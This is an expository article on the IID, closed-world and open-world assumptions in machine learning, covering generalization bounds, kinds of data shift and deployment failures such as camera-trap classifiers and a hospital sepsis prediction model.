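# Closed-world learning, learning under data shift and open-world learning: what each assumes and how deployment breaks it

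## What does the IID assumption say, and what does it buy?

Machine learning builds programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. Such a program works on new data only if the new data resemble the examples in some respect, and branches of the field differ in how much resemblance they assume. The strictest assumption in common use is that the training examples and the data the program is used on are independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. Statisticians call such data IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Learning under data shift relaxes this assumption by letting the distribution change, and open-world learning relaxes it further by also allowing kinds of object that never occurred in training.

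The task here is classification, in which a function called a classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label from a fixed list of classes. Ecologists, for instance, use classifiers to sort pictures from motion-triggered cameras in the wild ("camera traps") by species. To build one, people label thousands of pictures by hand and split them into a training set and a test set. A learning algorithm fits the classifier to the training set. The test set is used only after that, to measure the test error, which is the share of test pictures the classifier gets wrong.

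Whoever deploys the classifier wants a different number: the probability that it will get the next picture wrong. If P is the distribution that produces pictures together with their correct labels, then

true error = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for a random example (x, y) from P

where f is the classifier, x the input and y the correct label. This is also the expected error, the average over everything P could produce. Nobody can compute it, because nobody has P. The test error is an estimate of it, and the case for trusting the estimate rests on the IID assumption.

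### Two halves, and how each fails

Identical distribution means that every example, in training, testing and use, comes from the same distribution P. Independence means that knowing some of the examples gives no further information about the others. Neither condition requires all outcomes to be equally likely, so repeated throws of the same loaded die are still IID.

Frames from the same video are not independent. Two frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split into training and test sets leaves many test frames with a near copy in the training set, and a model can score well by memorising. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025), which uses fixed cameras to monitor litter in city rivers, warns that random splits of such footage can give overestimated results. Woo (2026), in *The frame-level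 leakage trap*, measured the effect on an animated film of 23 scenes. The task was to separate surface colour from lighting, but leakage arises in the same way in classification. Splitting by frame instead of by whole scene raised the scores of three network designs by 1.6 to 2.0 decibels, and by more than 10 decibels after longer training. Ten decibels corresponds to a tenfold smaller squared error.

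The fault also occurs in datasets that aren't video. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) finds that the test set is not independent of the training set in 41 of the 128 datasets in the UCR archive, a standard time-series collection. In one of them, 37% of the test series are exact copies of training series. For *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of data-centre hardware, a random split would leave 75% of the test images with a near-duplicate in training. Its builders reduced that figure to zero by keeping each group of near-duplicates on the same side of the split.

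Moving a camera breaks the other half of the assumption, that training and test data are identically distributed. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. A classifier trained on pictures from ten of the locations misclassified 20.83% of test pictures from those locations and 41.08% from nine new ones. Leaving out pictures with no animal in them hardly changed the error rates (19.06% and 41.04%). The overall mix of species was similar in the two groups, so a change in species probably does not explain the higher error at new locations. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double, which suggests that the background is only part of the cause.

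### What a test set guarantees

Take a classifier that someone fixed before looking at the test set. For each of the n test examples, write down 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it does not. Under the IID assumption these records behave like n tosses of one biased coin, whose chance of landing heads is the true error, and the test error is the share of heads. Wassily Hoeffding published a bound in 1963 on how far that share can stray:

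Pr( |test error − true error| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 test examples. So with at least 95% probability, the test error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error. For example, a classifier that gets 8% of such a test set wrong very likely has a true error between 6.6% and 9.4%.

The formula doesn't depend on the classifier or on P, so a huge neural network and a three-line rule get the same guarantee. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives a figure of roughly 15,000 examples for a margin of one percentage point. That figure uses the version of the inequality that bounds deviations in one direction only; bounding them in both directions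 takes about 18,400.

Independence and identical distribution serve different purposes in this argument. The general form of the inequality, in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality*, requires the variables to be independent and bounded but allows their distributions to differ. It limits how far their sum is likely to be from its expected value. The proof uses independence to turn the expected value of a product, with one factor per example, into a product of expected values, which gives the bound its exponential form. Identical distribution is needed only afterwards, to equate the expected test error with the error in use.

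If the test examples are not independent, n overstates the amount of evidence. Suppose 10,000 test frames come from 100 scenes, and the frames within a scene are practically identical. The test set then has effectively 100 independent examples, and the margin is 13.6 points instead of 1.4. If the training and test sets share copies of the same examples, the choice of classifier depends on the test examples and the test error tends to be too low. The formula's margin does not account for this.

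### From one classifier to many

A learning algorithm searches through candidate classifiers and chooses the one that does best on the training data. That classifier may have done best by luck. A guarantee that holds for all the candidates at once accounts for this.

Suppose there are M of them. For any single candidate, the chance that its error on the sample strays by ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the M strays that far is at most the sum of those chances, 2M exp(−2nε²). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, solves this for the margin:

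ε = √( (ln 2M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

Here δ is the chance of failure one is willing to accept. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one candidate, 2.3 for a thousand and 3.0 for a million. It grows slowly because it depends on M only through the logarithm of M. The guarantee covers all the candidates at once, so it covers whichever one the algorithm picks, even though the algorithm used the same data to pick it.

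The same sum applies when researchers compare M finished models on one test set, but not when they design the second model after seeing the first one's test score, because the second model then depends on the test set. Dive into Deep Learning cites this problem, called adaptive overfitting, as a reason to use a test set as rarely as possible.

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave this kind of reasoning a general form, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its modern version, a family of rules is PAC learnable if a single algorithm can learn every rule in the family under every distribution of inputs. Given a limited number of random examples labelled by the rule, the algorithm must produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier whose error is at most ε. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning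 Theory*, explains that the definition needs "approximately" because the sample may never include some rare inputs, and "probably" because the sample as a whole may be very unrepresentative. Valiant also required the computation to finish in a feasible time.

Most useful families of rules are infinite, such as the straight lines in a plane, so we can't count their candidate rules. But many lines label a finite set of points the same way, and it is enough to count the different labellings. Lines can divide three suitably placed points into two classes in all eight possible ways, but they can't divide any set of four points in all sixteen. A family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, which is three for lines. Ignoring computing time, a family is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite.

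For large neural networks, these advance guarantees are mostly too loose to use. Such networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, as Zhao notes, so a bound based on what they could fit barely constrains their error on new data. Practitioners therefore measure error on a test set instead, relying mostly on the simple Hoeffding argument.

### The step that fails when the data change

Valiant illustrates the theory with an urn of marbles. Suppose the marbles are of ten types, in any proportions. By the paper's bound, after about 2,900 random draws there is a more than 99% probability that the types not yet drawn make up less than 1% of the urn. This guarantee applies only to the urn the marbles were drawn from.

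Let P now be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution, the one that produces the examples a classifier meets in use. Run the Hoeffding argument again with 10,000 test examples from P. The records are still independent, each is still 0 or 1, and their average still lies within 1.4 points of its expected value. The bound holds. But it is a bound on the distance to the error under P, and the step that equated this with the error in use is no longer valid. Zhao writes the relation as

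error under Q = error under P + Δ

where Δ is the price of changing distributions. More test examples from P narrow the uncertainty about the first term and leave Δ exactly where it was. The camera-trap experiment gives a sense of proportion. The test set from familiar locations held 15,827 pictures, for which the Hoeffding margin would be 1.1 points if all of them were independent. The error at new locations was 20 points higher. Limiting Δ in advance takes further assumptions about how Q relates to P. A class that is absent from training and appears in use is one way for the two to differ, so the IID assumption rules out new classes as well.

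A random split of one dataset cannot reveal Δ, because it gives both parts the same distribution by construction. If all the pictures come from ten cameras, the test pictures come from those same ten. Beery and colleagues deliberately used this kind of mixing at the familiar locations, training on even days and testing on odd ones, because splitting at a single date would have added seasonal changes in vegetation and animals to the comparison. This was a sound way to isolate the effect of location, but it removed the seasonal changes that someone who plans to run the classifier next season needs to know about.

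The remedy is to split the data by whatever will differ in deployment, such as date. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) reports such a test for a network that sorts malicious programs into families from pictures of their code. The network was 20.62% accurate when trained on programs that appeared up to January 2020 and tested on later ones, and 45.37% accurate on random splits of the same size. Shift does not account for all of that 25-point difference, because the random splits also had more near-duplicates. In them, 17 to 18% of the test images had a near-duplicate in training, compared with 2.3% in the split by date. Both the lack of shift and the duplicates raised accuracy on the random splits, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

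Camera-trap researchers have known about the problem for years. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) notes that most earlier systems used the same camera locations for training and testing. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which covers a detector for British mammals, still cautions that good scores on held-out pictures do not show that the model will work at a new site, and that accuracy routinely drops on first deployment.

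### Where the assumption came from, and why it stayed

The IID assumption is older than machine learning. In statistics, an IID sample is a random sample. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis built a theory of learning on this assumption in a series of papers that began in the 1960s, and Valiant brought in the limits of computation two decades later. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) still cites Vapnik when it calls IID the primary assumption of any machine-learning model.

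The IID assumption has lasted partly because it requires little else. Servedio points out that the PAC model allows any distribution, which keeps assumptions about the environment to a minimum, and that some link between training and use seems unavoidable. For example, an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah may find that knowledge useless in a rain forest.

Convenience probably mattered as much. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on, and anyone can do it without knowing where the model will be deployed. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts how such tests began as an aid to funding decisions and became the dominant way of evaluating models, until the case for a new method depended largely on beating the best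 previous score. These scores don't reflect errors that appear only after deployment, unless the benchmark splits its data by site or date.

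## What do the closed-world, data-shift and open-world paradigms each assume?

A test set split by site or date can show how much a changed distribution lowers a classifier's performance, but it usually includes only the classes the classifier learned. The closed-world assumption is that this list of classes is complete. The term comes from the logic of databases and was later adopted in machine learning.

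### Databases that answer "no"

In *On Closed World Data Bases*, Reiter (1977) gave the name "closed-world assumption" to the rule that a question-answering program should treat any fact it cannot prove from its database as false. For example, an airline's database lists every flight and the cities it connects. If it has no entry showing that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, the sensible conclusion is that the flight does not. Under the open-world assumption, failing to find a proof leaves the question open.

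Another of Reiter's examples has four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C). The database records that a teaches A and B, b teaches B, and c teaches C. If a user asks who does not teach B, the answer under the closed-world assumption is c and d. Under the open-world assumption the program can name nobody, because the database lacks the facts that c and d do not teach B. To get the expected answer this way, someone would have to enter eight negative facts beside the four positive ones. In most subjects negative facts outnumber positive ones by far more than that, so leaving them out saves a great deal of work. But whoever maintains a closed-world database has to know everything about the subject. If nobody knows whether a teaches C, the program will still answer that a does not.

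A typical neural-network classifier closes its world in a comparable way. It computes a score z for each of its m known classes and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c ∣ x) = exp(z_c) / ( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_m) )

The known classes share all the probability, whatever the input. Evidence against "dog" raises the probability of "chicken", even if the picture shows a car. Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, warn that this kind of normalisation assumes a complete list of classes. They discuss a classifier that picks the class whose average training example is nearest to the input, with minus half the distance as the score. If two class averages lie 10 units apart on a line, any input beyond the second is 10 units farther from the first. The second class therefore gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 99.3%, whether the input lies one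 unit beyond its average or a million.

Reiter's database program and a closed-world classifier both assume a complete list, but they use it differently and make different errors when it is incomplete. Reiter's program rejects a true statement (that a flight exists), while the classifier outputs a false one (that the car is a chicken). Reiter showed that the closed-world rule can contradict a database that contains an either-or statement. If the database records only that a or b has some property, the program can't prove that a has it or that b has it, so it concludes that neither does. He proved that the rule never contradicts a consistent database without such statements. A classifier also relies on an either-or statement, "this input belongs to class 1 or class 2 or … class m", and avoids the contradiction only because it assigns the alternatives probabilities instead of trying to prove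 them. A complete list is much easier to arrange for an airline, which decides its own timetable, than for an ecologist, who can't control which animals walk past a camera.

### From computer vision to text

Computer-vision researchers took up the problem in the early 2010s. Bendale and Boult trace the closed-world assumption to the field's tools, which treat recognition as picking the most likely class from a fixed set. In 2013 Walter Scheirer and colleagues formulated the alternative, open-set recognition, in which a system classifies examples of known classes and rejects examples of new ones. They wrote that "labeling something new, novel or unknown should always be a valid outcome".

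Bendale and Boult argued that a system in use must learn the classes it rejects as well as reject them. Their definition of open-world recognition has three parts. A recognition function with a novelty detector returns a known class, or 0 for "unknown". A labelling process, carried out by people in their paper, then sorts the unknowns into classes. Finally, an incremental learning function adds a recogniser for each new class to the existing ones. They wanted incremental learning because retraining everything did not scale. At the time, a neural network for 1,000 categories took five or six days of processor time to train.

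In *Breaking the Closed World Assumption in Text Classification*, Fei and Liu (2016) applied the idea to documents. They had in mind social scientists who use a classifier to collect posts on a few topics from a source that covers many. Their classifier has a label for each of m topics and an (m+1)th label for everything else. They call this "open (world) classification", although the classifier only rejects new classes and doesn't learn them, which vision researchers call open-set recognition. Older papers therefore use "open-world" both for systems that only reject new classes and for systems that also learn them. Bing Liu has since used the term in the fuller sense. His University of Illinois at Chicago web page, *Open-World Machine Learning and Classification*, lists three tasks: classify known classes and reject the rest, find out what the rejected classes are, and learn them without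 retraining from scratch.

### Three ways for a distribution to change

New classes are only one way for deployment to differ from training. The others leave the list of classes alone, and they are easiest to describe with the two distributions of the previous section, P for training and Q for deployment. The probability of an input x together with its label y factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y ∣ x) P(x) = P(x ∣ y) P(y)

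P(x) is the frequency of each input and P(y) that of each class. P(y ∣ x) is the probability of a label given the input, which is what a classifier tries to learn, and P(x ∣ y) describes what the members of a class look like. Liu, Robertson and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents*, define three kinds of data shift with these quantities, following a 2012 paper by Jose Moreno-Torres and colleagues:

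- covariate shift: P(x) ≠ Q(x), but P(y ∣ x) = Q(y ∣ x)
- prior shift: P(y) ≠ Q(y), but P(x ∣ y) = Q(x ∣ y)
- concept drift: P(y ∣ x) ≠ Q(y ∣ x), but P(x) = Q(x)

In the most general case both P(x) and P(y ∣ x) change, and none of the three definitions applies.

Suppose a camera photographs only coyotes and deer, and a classifier uses only whether each picture was taken at night or during the day. Half the training pictures show coyotes, and 80% of the coyote pictures but only 20% of the deer pictures were taken at night. Each type of shift changes one thing from the training data. Under covariate shift, the share of pictures taken at night rises to 90%. Under prior shift, the share of pictures showing coyotes falls to 10%. Under concept drift, the two species partly swap their habits, so coyotes appear in only 40% of night pictures and in 60% of day pictures.

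| | Night pictures, P(x) | Coyote pictures, P(y) | Coyotes among night pictures, P(y∣x) | Night among coyote pictures, P(x∣y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Covariate shift | 90% | 74% | 80% | 97% |
| Prior shift | 26% | 10% | 31% | 80% |
| Concept drift | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |

Each definition holds one quantity fixed, but others can change as a result. Under covariate shift, class frequencies also change. The share of coyotes rises from 50% to 74% because the camera now works mostly at the hours when coyotes are active. Under prior shift, each species behaves as before, but a night picture that would probably have shown a coyote now probably shows a deer. A classifier that has learned "night means coyote" makes mistakes under both prior shift and concept drift, but each requires a different fix.

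Papers use the names of these shifts inconsistently, so the formulas are a better guide to which correction applies. *Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) describes prior shift as a change in P(y) with P(y ∣ x) held fixed. Under that condition, the class frequencies can change only if the input distribution does, so this is covariate shift by Liu and colleagues' definitions. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) uses "label shift", a common synonym for prior shift, for a change in the labels while the input distribution stays the same. One of its examples is a cough, which pointed to a possible coronavirus infection during the COVID-19 pandemic but is little cause for concern today. If the class frequencies change while the input distribution stays the same, P(y ∣ x) must have changed for at least some inputs, which is concept drift.

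### What each paradigm allows and requires

Liu and colleagues order the paradigms by how closely they think each meets the needs of real-world learning, starting from the IID assumption. The closed-world assumption comes next. It holds that no new classes appear, though other kinds of shift may occur, and any learning that relies on it is closed-world learning. Learning under data shift handles certain kinds of shift but not new classes. Open-world learning detects both shifts and novel inputs, then learns the new classes after people have labelled them. Engineers still decide when to update the model in open-world learning, so Liu and colleagues propose a further step in which the system starts the learning itself.

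The table below compares the paradigms, with a separate row for each kind of data shift. "As a result" means that a quantity can change because another one has.

| Paradigm | May P(x) change? | May P(y) change? | May P(y∣x) change? | May new classes appear? | What the learner must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning under the IID assumption | no | no | no | only rare ones that the training sample missed | fit the training data without memorising it |
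| Closed-world learning | yes | yes | yes | no | give every input a known class |
| Learning under covariate shift | yes | as a result | no | no | do well on the inputs that are common in use |
| Learning under prior shift | as a result | yes | as a result | no | adjust to the new class frequencies |
| Learning under concept drift | no | as a result | yes | no | replace outdated links between inputs and labels |
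| Open-world learning | yes | yes | yes | yes | classify known classes, detect novel inputs, add new classes once they have labels |

A "yes" in the closed-world row means only that the closed-world assumption allows a change of distribution. An ordinary closed-world learner does nothing to handle one. The doubled error rate that Beery and colleagues measured at new camera sites is the kind of loss that can happen even when the closed-world assumption holds.

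The table also shows that the assumptions do not steadily loosen from one paradigm to the next. A method for covariate shift assumes that P(y ∣ x) stays fixed, which the closed-world assumption does not require, and this extra assumption helps it handle the change. Some such restriction seems unavoidable because, as Zhou points out, learning is not always possible if the distribution can change arbitrarily at every moment in unknown ways.

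Liu and colleagues don't cover how to update a model for ordinary data shift, arguing that a system that can handle new classes can handle the other changes relatively easily. That looks too optimistic for concept drift. In the coyote example, the share of night pictures stays at 50%, so the inputs alone don't reveal the change, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss it.

### Does a closed world rule out shift?

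By these definitions, the closed-world assumption is weaker than the IID assumption. Moving a classifier to new cameras that photograph the same species breaks the IID assumption but not the closed-world one. The IID assumption nearly guarantees a closed world, because a class can then be new only if the training sample missed it by chance. If a class makes up one picture in 1,000, the chance that it is absent from 10,000 independent training pictures is about 1 in 22,000. For a class that makes up one picture in 10,000, the chance is 37%.

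Other authors define the closed-world assumption more strictly. Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes (November 2026) define a "closed set assumption" that no other classes and no other distribution exist, so a change of distribution violates it too. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses "closed-world assumption" to mean that the environment is stationary and the model stays fixed after deployment.

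Even Liu's own group has defined the closed-world assumption in different ways. *AI Autonomy* (2022), by the same four authors as the 2021 paper, says it excludes new instances as well as new classes, and sets data shift aside as a subject that others have covered. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Mazumder and Liu, 2022) calls classical machine learning closed-world because it makes the IID assumption, which nearly equates the closed-world and IID assumptions.

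The disagreement is mostly in the wording. *AI Autonomy*, Mazumder and Liu later in the same chapter, and Zhu and colleagues all write the assumption as a formula about labels alone, which requires every class that appears in use to appear in training too. Zhu and colleagues write that the two sets of classes are equal. Costache and colleagues give the same condition in words. The weaker reading, which restricts only the labels, is also more useful, because the strict reading leaves no name for the assumption that still holds when the cameras change. The difference matters when someone announces a method that "drops the closed-world assumption", because on the strict reading the method might only handle blurred photographs of familiar classes.

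### When is a tiger a new class?

Liu and colleagues give the example of a learner whose training examples of the class "animal" are dogs and chickens. If it is then shown a tiger, "animal" is still the correct label. This is covariate shift, because this kind of input was absent from training but the rule for labelling it has not changed. If the classes had been "dog" and "chicken", the tiger would have belonged to a new class.

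The picture alone therefore doesn't determine whether an existing label fits. Liu and colleagues define an input's novelty score as its distance from the training examples of the nearest class, and they count the input as novel if the score reaches a chosen threshold. The tiger can get the same high score under both sets of labels, so the score doesn't show whether an existing label fits either. Liu and colleagues note that people normally make that decision. A workable test is whether someone who had to use the training labels could give a correct one.

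The right behaviour therefore differs. A classifier that answers "animal" has generalised well, but one that answers "dog" should have rejected the picture. Definitions of out-of-distribution data also differ on such cases. Valdenegro-Toro counts breeds missing from the training set as out of distribution for a classifier of cats and dogs, even though "dog" is the correct answer for a dog of an unfamiliar breed. A detector that applied this definition perfectly would reject pictures that its users want classified.

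Not every strange input calls for a new class. *AI Autonomy* distinguishes absolute novelty, something never seen before, from contextual novelty, such as a deer in a crowded city street. The deer belongs to a known class, and only its surroundings are unusual. An outlier may also be familiar, such as a chief executive's salary, which is far from those of other employees but doesn't need a new class. A one-off anomaly may be entirely new and still not be worth a class, because it will never recur.

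### Other ways to divide the field

Liu and colleagues consider changes in the distribution and the list of classes. Zhou's broader scheme, "open-environment machine learning", also allows changes in the objective and the available features (the measurements that make up an input). His running example is a system that monitors forest disease through sensors. An invasive insect may bring a disease the region has never had, which is a new class. A model built in summer has to work in winter, which is a change of distribution. Sensors run out of battery and technicians install new ones, so the inputs lose and gain measurements. Once the system is accurate enough, its operators may care more about saving energy than about further accuracy, which is a change of objective.

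The last two changes do not fit in the table above. When sensors disappear, P and Q no longer describe the same kind of input, so P(x) and Q(x) cannot be compared. Zhou describes two remedies. If some sensors will survive, one can train a second model on those sensors alone while the full set still works, and use it later. If the new sensors start before the old ones stop, one can use data from the short overlap to learn a mapping from new readings to old ones, then run the original model on the mapped readings. When the objective changes, the model may be wrong for the job even if every example is still an independent draw from the original distribution.

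Costache and colleagues, in their survey of text classification, sort the classes themselves. Their grid, which builds on earlier work by Chuanxing Geng and colleagues, depends on whether the training data contain examples of a class and whether the designers have identified it:

| | Designers have identified the class | Designers have not identified the class |
|---|---|---|
| Training data contain examples | "known known": ordinary supervised learning | "known unknown": learning with a background class |
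| Training data contain no examples | "unknown known": zero-shot learning | "unknown unknown": open-set recognition |

A background class is a single extra label for miscellaneous examples that belong to none of the classes of interest. Zero-shot learning means classifying inputs into classes that the designers can name or describe but have no examples of, so it needs another source of information about those classes. One method in the survey uses a model that predicts whether one text implies another. The method tests whether an article implies the sentence "The previous text is about politics", repeats the test for every candidate topic, and picks the topic with the most confident "yes".

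A closed world can mean that every class had training examples, or only that every class is on the classifier's list. Zero-shot learning assumes only the second. Costache and colleagues point out that a zero-shot classifier's list is fixed, so it can't handle a topic that nobody thought to include, as COVID-19 would have been for news classifiers built before December 2019. For this reason, Zhou does not count learning with unseen but known classes as a departure from the closed environment. He treats classifiers with a reject option similarly, because they assume that all classes are known and decline to answer when the choice among those classes is too close.

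Papers use the terms "known" and "unknown" differently. Valdenegro-Toro's grid has the same four names as Costache and colleagues' grid, but he defines the categories by what a model is aware of. His "known unknowns" are classes that a model allows for but was not trained on, which is the basic setting of open-set recognition. In Costache and colleagues' grid, "known unknowns" are background examples that are already in the training data.

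Zhu and colleagues divide open-world learning into three tasks: rejecting unknown inputs, discovering the new classes among them, and adding those classes to the classifier. In the second task, novel class discovery, an algorithm uses what it learned from the known classes to group the rejected inputs into new ones. Bendale and Boult, like Liu and colleagues, instead rely on people to label the rejected inputs.

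Zhu and colleagues also separate two research areas that deal with rejection. Studies of out-of-distribution detection usually take their unfamiliar inputs from an unrelated dataset and measure only how well a method tells them from familiar ones. Studies of open-set recognition hold back some classes of a single dataset and also measure accuracy on the remaining classes. Scores from the two are not comparable, because telling a house number from an animal is much easier than telling an unfamiliar species of deer from a familiar one.

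## Why does deployment so often break these assumptions?

A classifier's designers can't check these assumptions at training time, because the assumptions are about data that don't exist yet. They mostly fail for ordinary reasons. Time passes, a hospital installs a model built elsewhere, or people change their behaviour because of the model's decisions. These causes break different assumptions and call for different fixes.

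### Time passes

Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a shop's recommendation system that works all winter, then keeps recommending Santa hats long after Christmas. The same customers now want different things, which is concept drift. It also describes an advertising model that nobody updated when the iPad came out. If the model has to name the device a customer is using, the iPad is a new class, and the closed-world assumption fails as well.

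Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models age. Their 32 datasets covered the weather in Basel, patient delays at four hospital clinics, departure delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks. They paired each dataset with four standard kinds of model, from a linear regression to a neural network, which gave 128 pairs. In each simulated deployment they trained a model on the year of data before a random date t₀, tested it again dT days later, and compared the two errors:

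relative error = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

MSE is the mean squared error, and a ratio of 1 means the model has not got worse. The models predicted numbers, so no new class could appear, and Vela and colleagues left out datasets with abrupt changes. The models still got worse with age in 91% of the pairs. Some declined slowly, but one neural network stayed accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while a linear regression on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Since 26 of the 32 datasets cover airports or stocks, the 91% is not a failure rate for machine learning in general.

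If the data were IID, a model's expected error on day 500 would equal its expected error on day 1, so a lasting rise means that one half of the assumption has failed. Either the distribution changed, or the first test days looked easy because neighbouring days are not independent. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that ageing is a phenomenon of its own, which drift in the data can trigger but not fully explain. Their study does give good evidence that the amount of drift is a poor guide to how much the error rises, which also depends on the model. A random forest, for instance, predicts averages of values from its training data, so it can never predict a stock price above the highest one in that data, while a linear regression can.

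### Selective training data

A model can also be unsuited to its task from the first day of use. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from sick patients but struggled to get it from healthy men, so it asked university students to donate. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. Testing it on a random split of the same samples would have confirmed the near-perfect score. In use, however, the test would have had to tell sick older men from healthy older men, and the training data contained no healthy older men. The book describes this as extreme covariate shift, which the usual corrections probably could not have helped.

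Designers sometimes skew a dataset on purpose. Image collections often hold the same number of pictures of every class, say 1,000 of each of 1,000 classes, although some of the objects are far more common than others. A classifier trained on such a collection faces prior shift as soon as it is deployed.

### A new hospital and a new definition

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs and often kills. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic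 had reported. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. When set to alert at scores of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

The main assumption at fault here was that the label y meant the same thing in training and in use, although the failure looks like the result of moving the model to a new population. When the meaning of y changes, P(y ∣ x) changes too. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had taken its labels from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The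 Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and discarded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined onset differently.

A model's performance also seems to depend on where it is used. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), the first Epic model's AUC in outside tests has ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

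The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the patients at every hospital at once. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients triggering an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before their health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Part of the rise came from having fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and held 6,634 patients instead of 10,159, so an unchanged 953 alerts a day would have been 14%. But daily alerts also rose by 43%, to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. Nobody measured the alerts' accuracy, so many of the extra ones may have been right. Although COVID-19 was a new disease, it did not add a new class for this model, because every patient still either developed sepsis or did not.

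The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, lets each hospital tune the model to its own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. But the cutoff score that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would catch fewer than 60% if it used Emory's cutoff. At the four systems' own cutoffs, only 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis. These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers recommend that every hospital test the model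 on its own patients.

### Decisions that change the data

In the cases so far, using the model had little effect on the deployment distribution Q. In performative prediction, using the model changes Q, so Q depends on the classifier f and we can write it as Q_f. Retraining on data from Q_f produces a new classifier, whose decisions can change the distribution again.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) analyses this problem in medicine, where the purpose of a prediction is often to prevent the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would fall ill without treatment. Its precision, the share of its alerts that are right, is 40%. If doctors treat all 100 patients and prevent half of the 40 cases, the records will show 20 cases among 100 alerts, and anyone who checks them will conclude that the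 precision is 20%. More effective treatment would lower the measured precision further, and a hospital might abandon the model for that reason.

Ansari and colleagues derive a correction:

true precision = observed precision − (change in the case rate caused by the model) / (share of patients with an alert)

In the example, the model lowers the case rate from 5% to 3%, so the true precision is 0.20 + 0.02/0.10 = 0.40. In practice, the change in the case rate is unknown. Estimating it requires estimating the treatment's effect from records in which doctors chose whom to treat, and no test can rule out that they chose for reasons missing from the records. Ansari and colleagues have so far tested the correction only in simulations. Withholding alerts from randomly chosen patients would avoid the problem, but it could put those patients at risk.

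Feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having a suspected infection if clinicians ordered both a culture (a laboratory test for microbes) and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders and so help create the label that marks the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the new model was introduced. All four sites had already used alerts from the old model, so introducing the new one was a smaller change than it would have been at a hospital new to such alerts.

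People may also change their behavior to get a better result from a model. In another example from Dive into Deep Learning, a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and applicants in sneakers tend to default, so it starts to lend by footwear. Soon every applicant wears Oxfords, but no one has become more creditworthy. The lender's own rule has changed P(y ∣ x). The lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its next training set has outcomes only for those it accepted.

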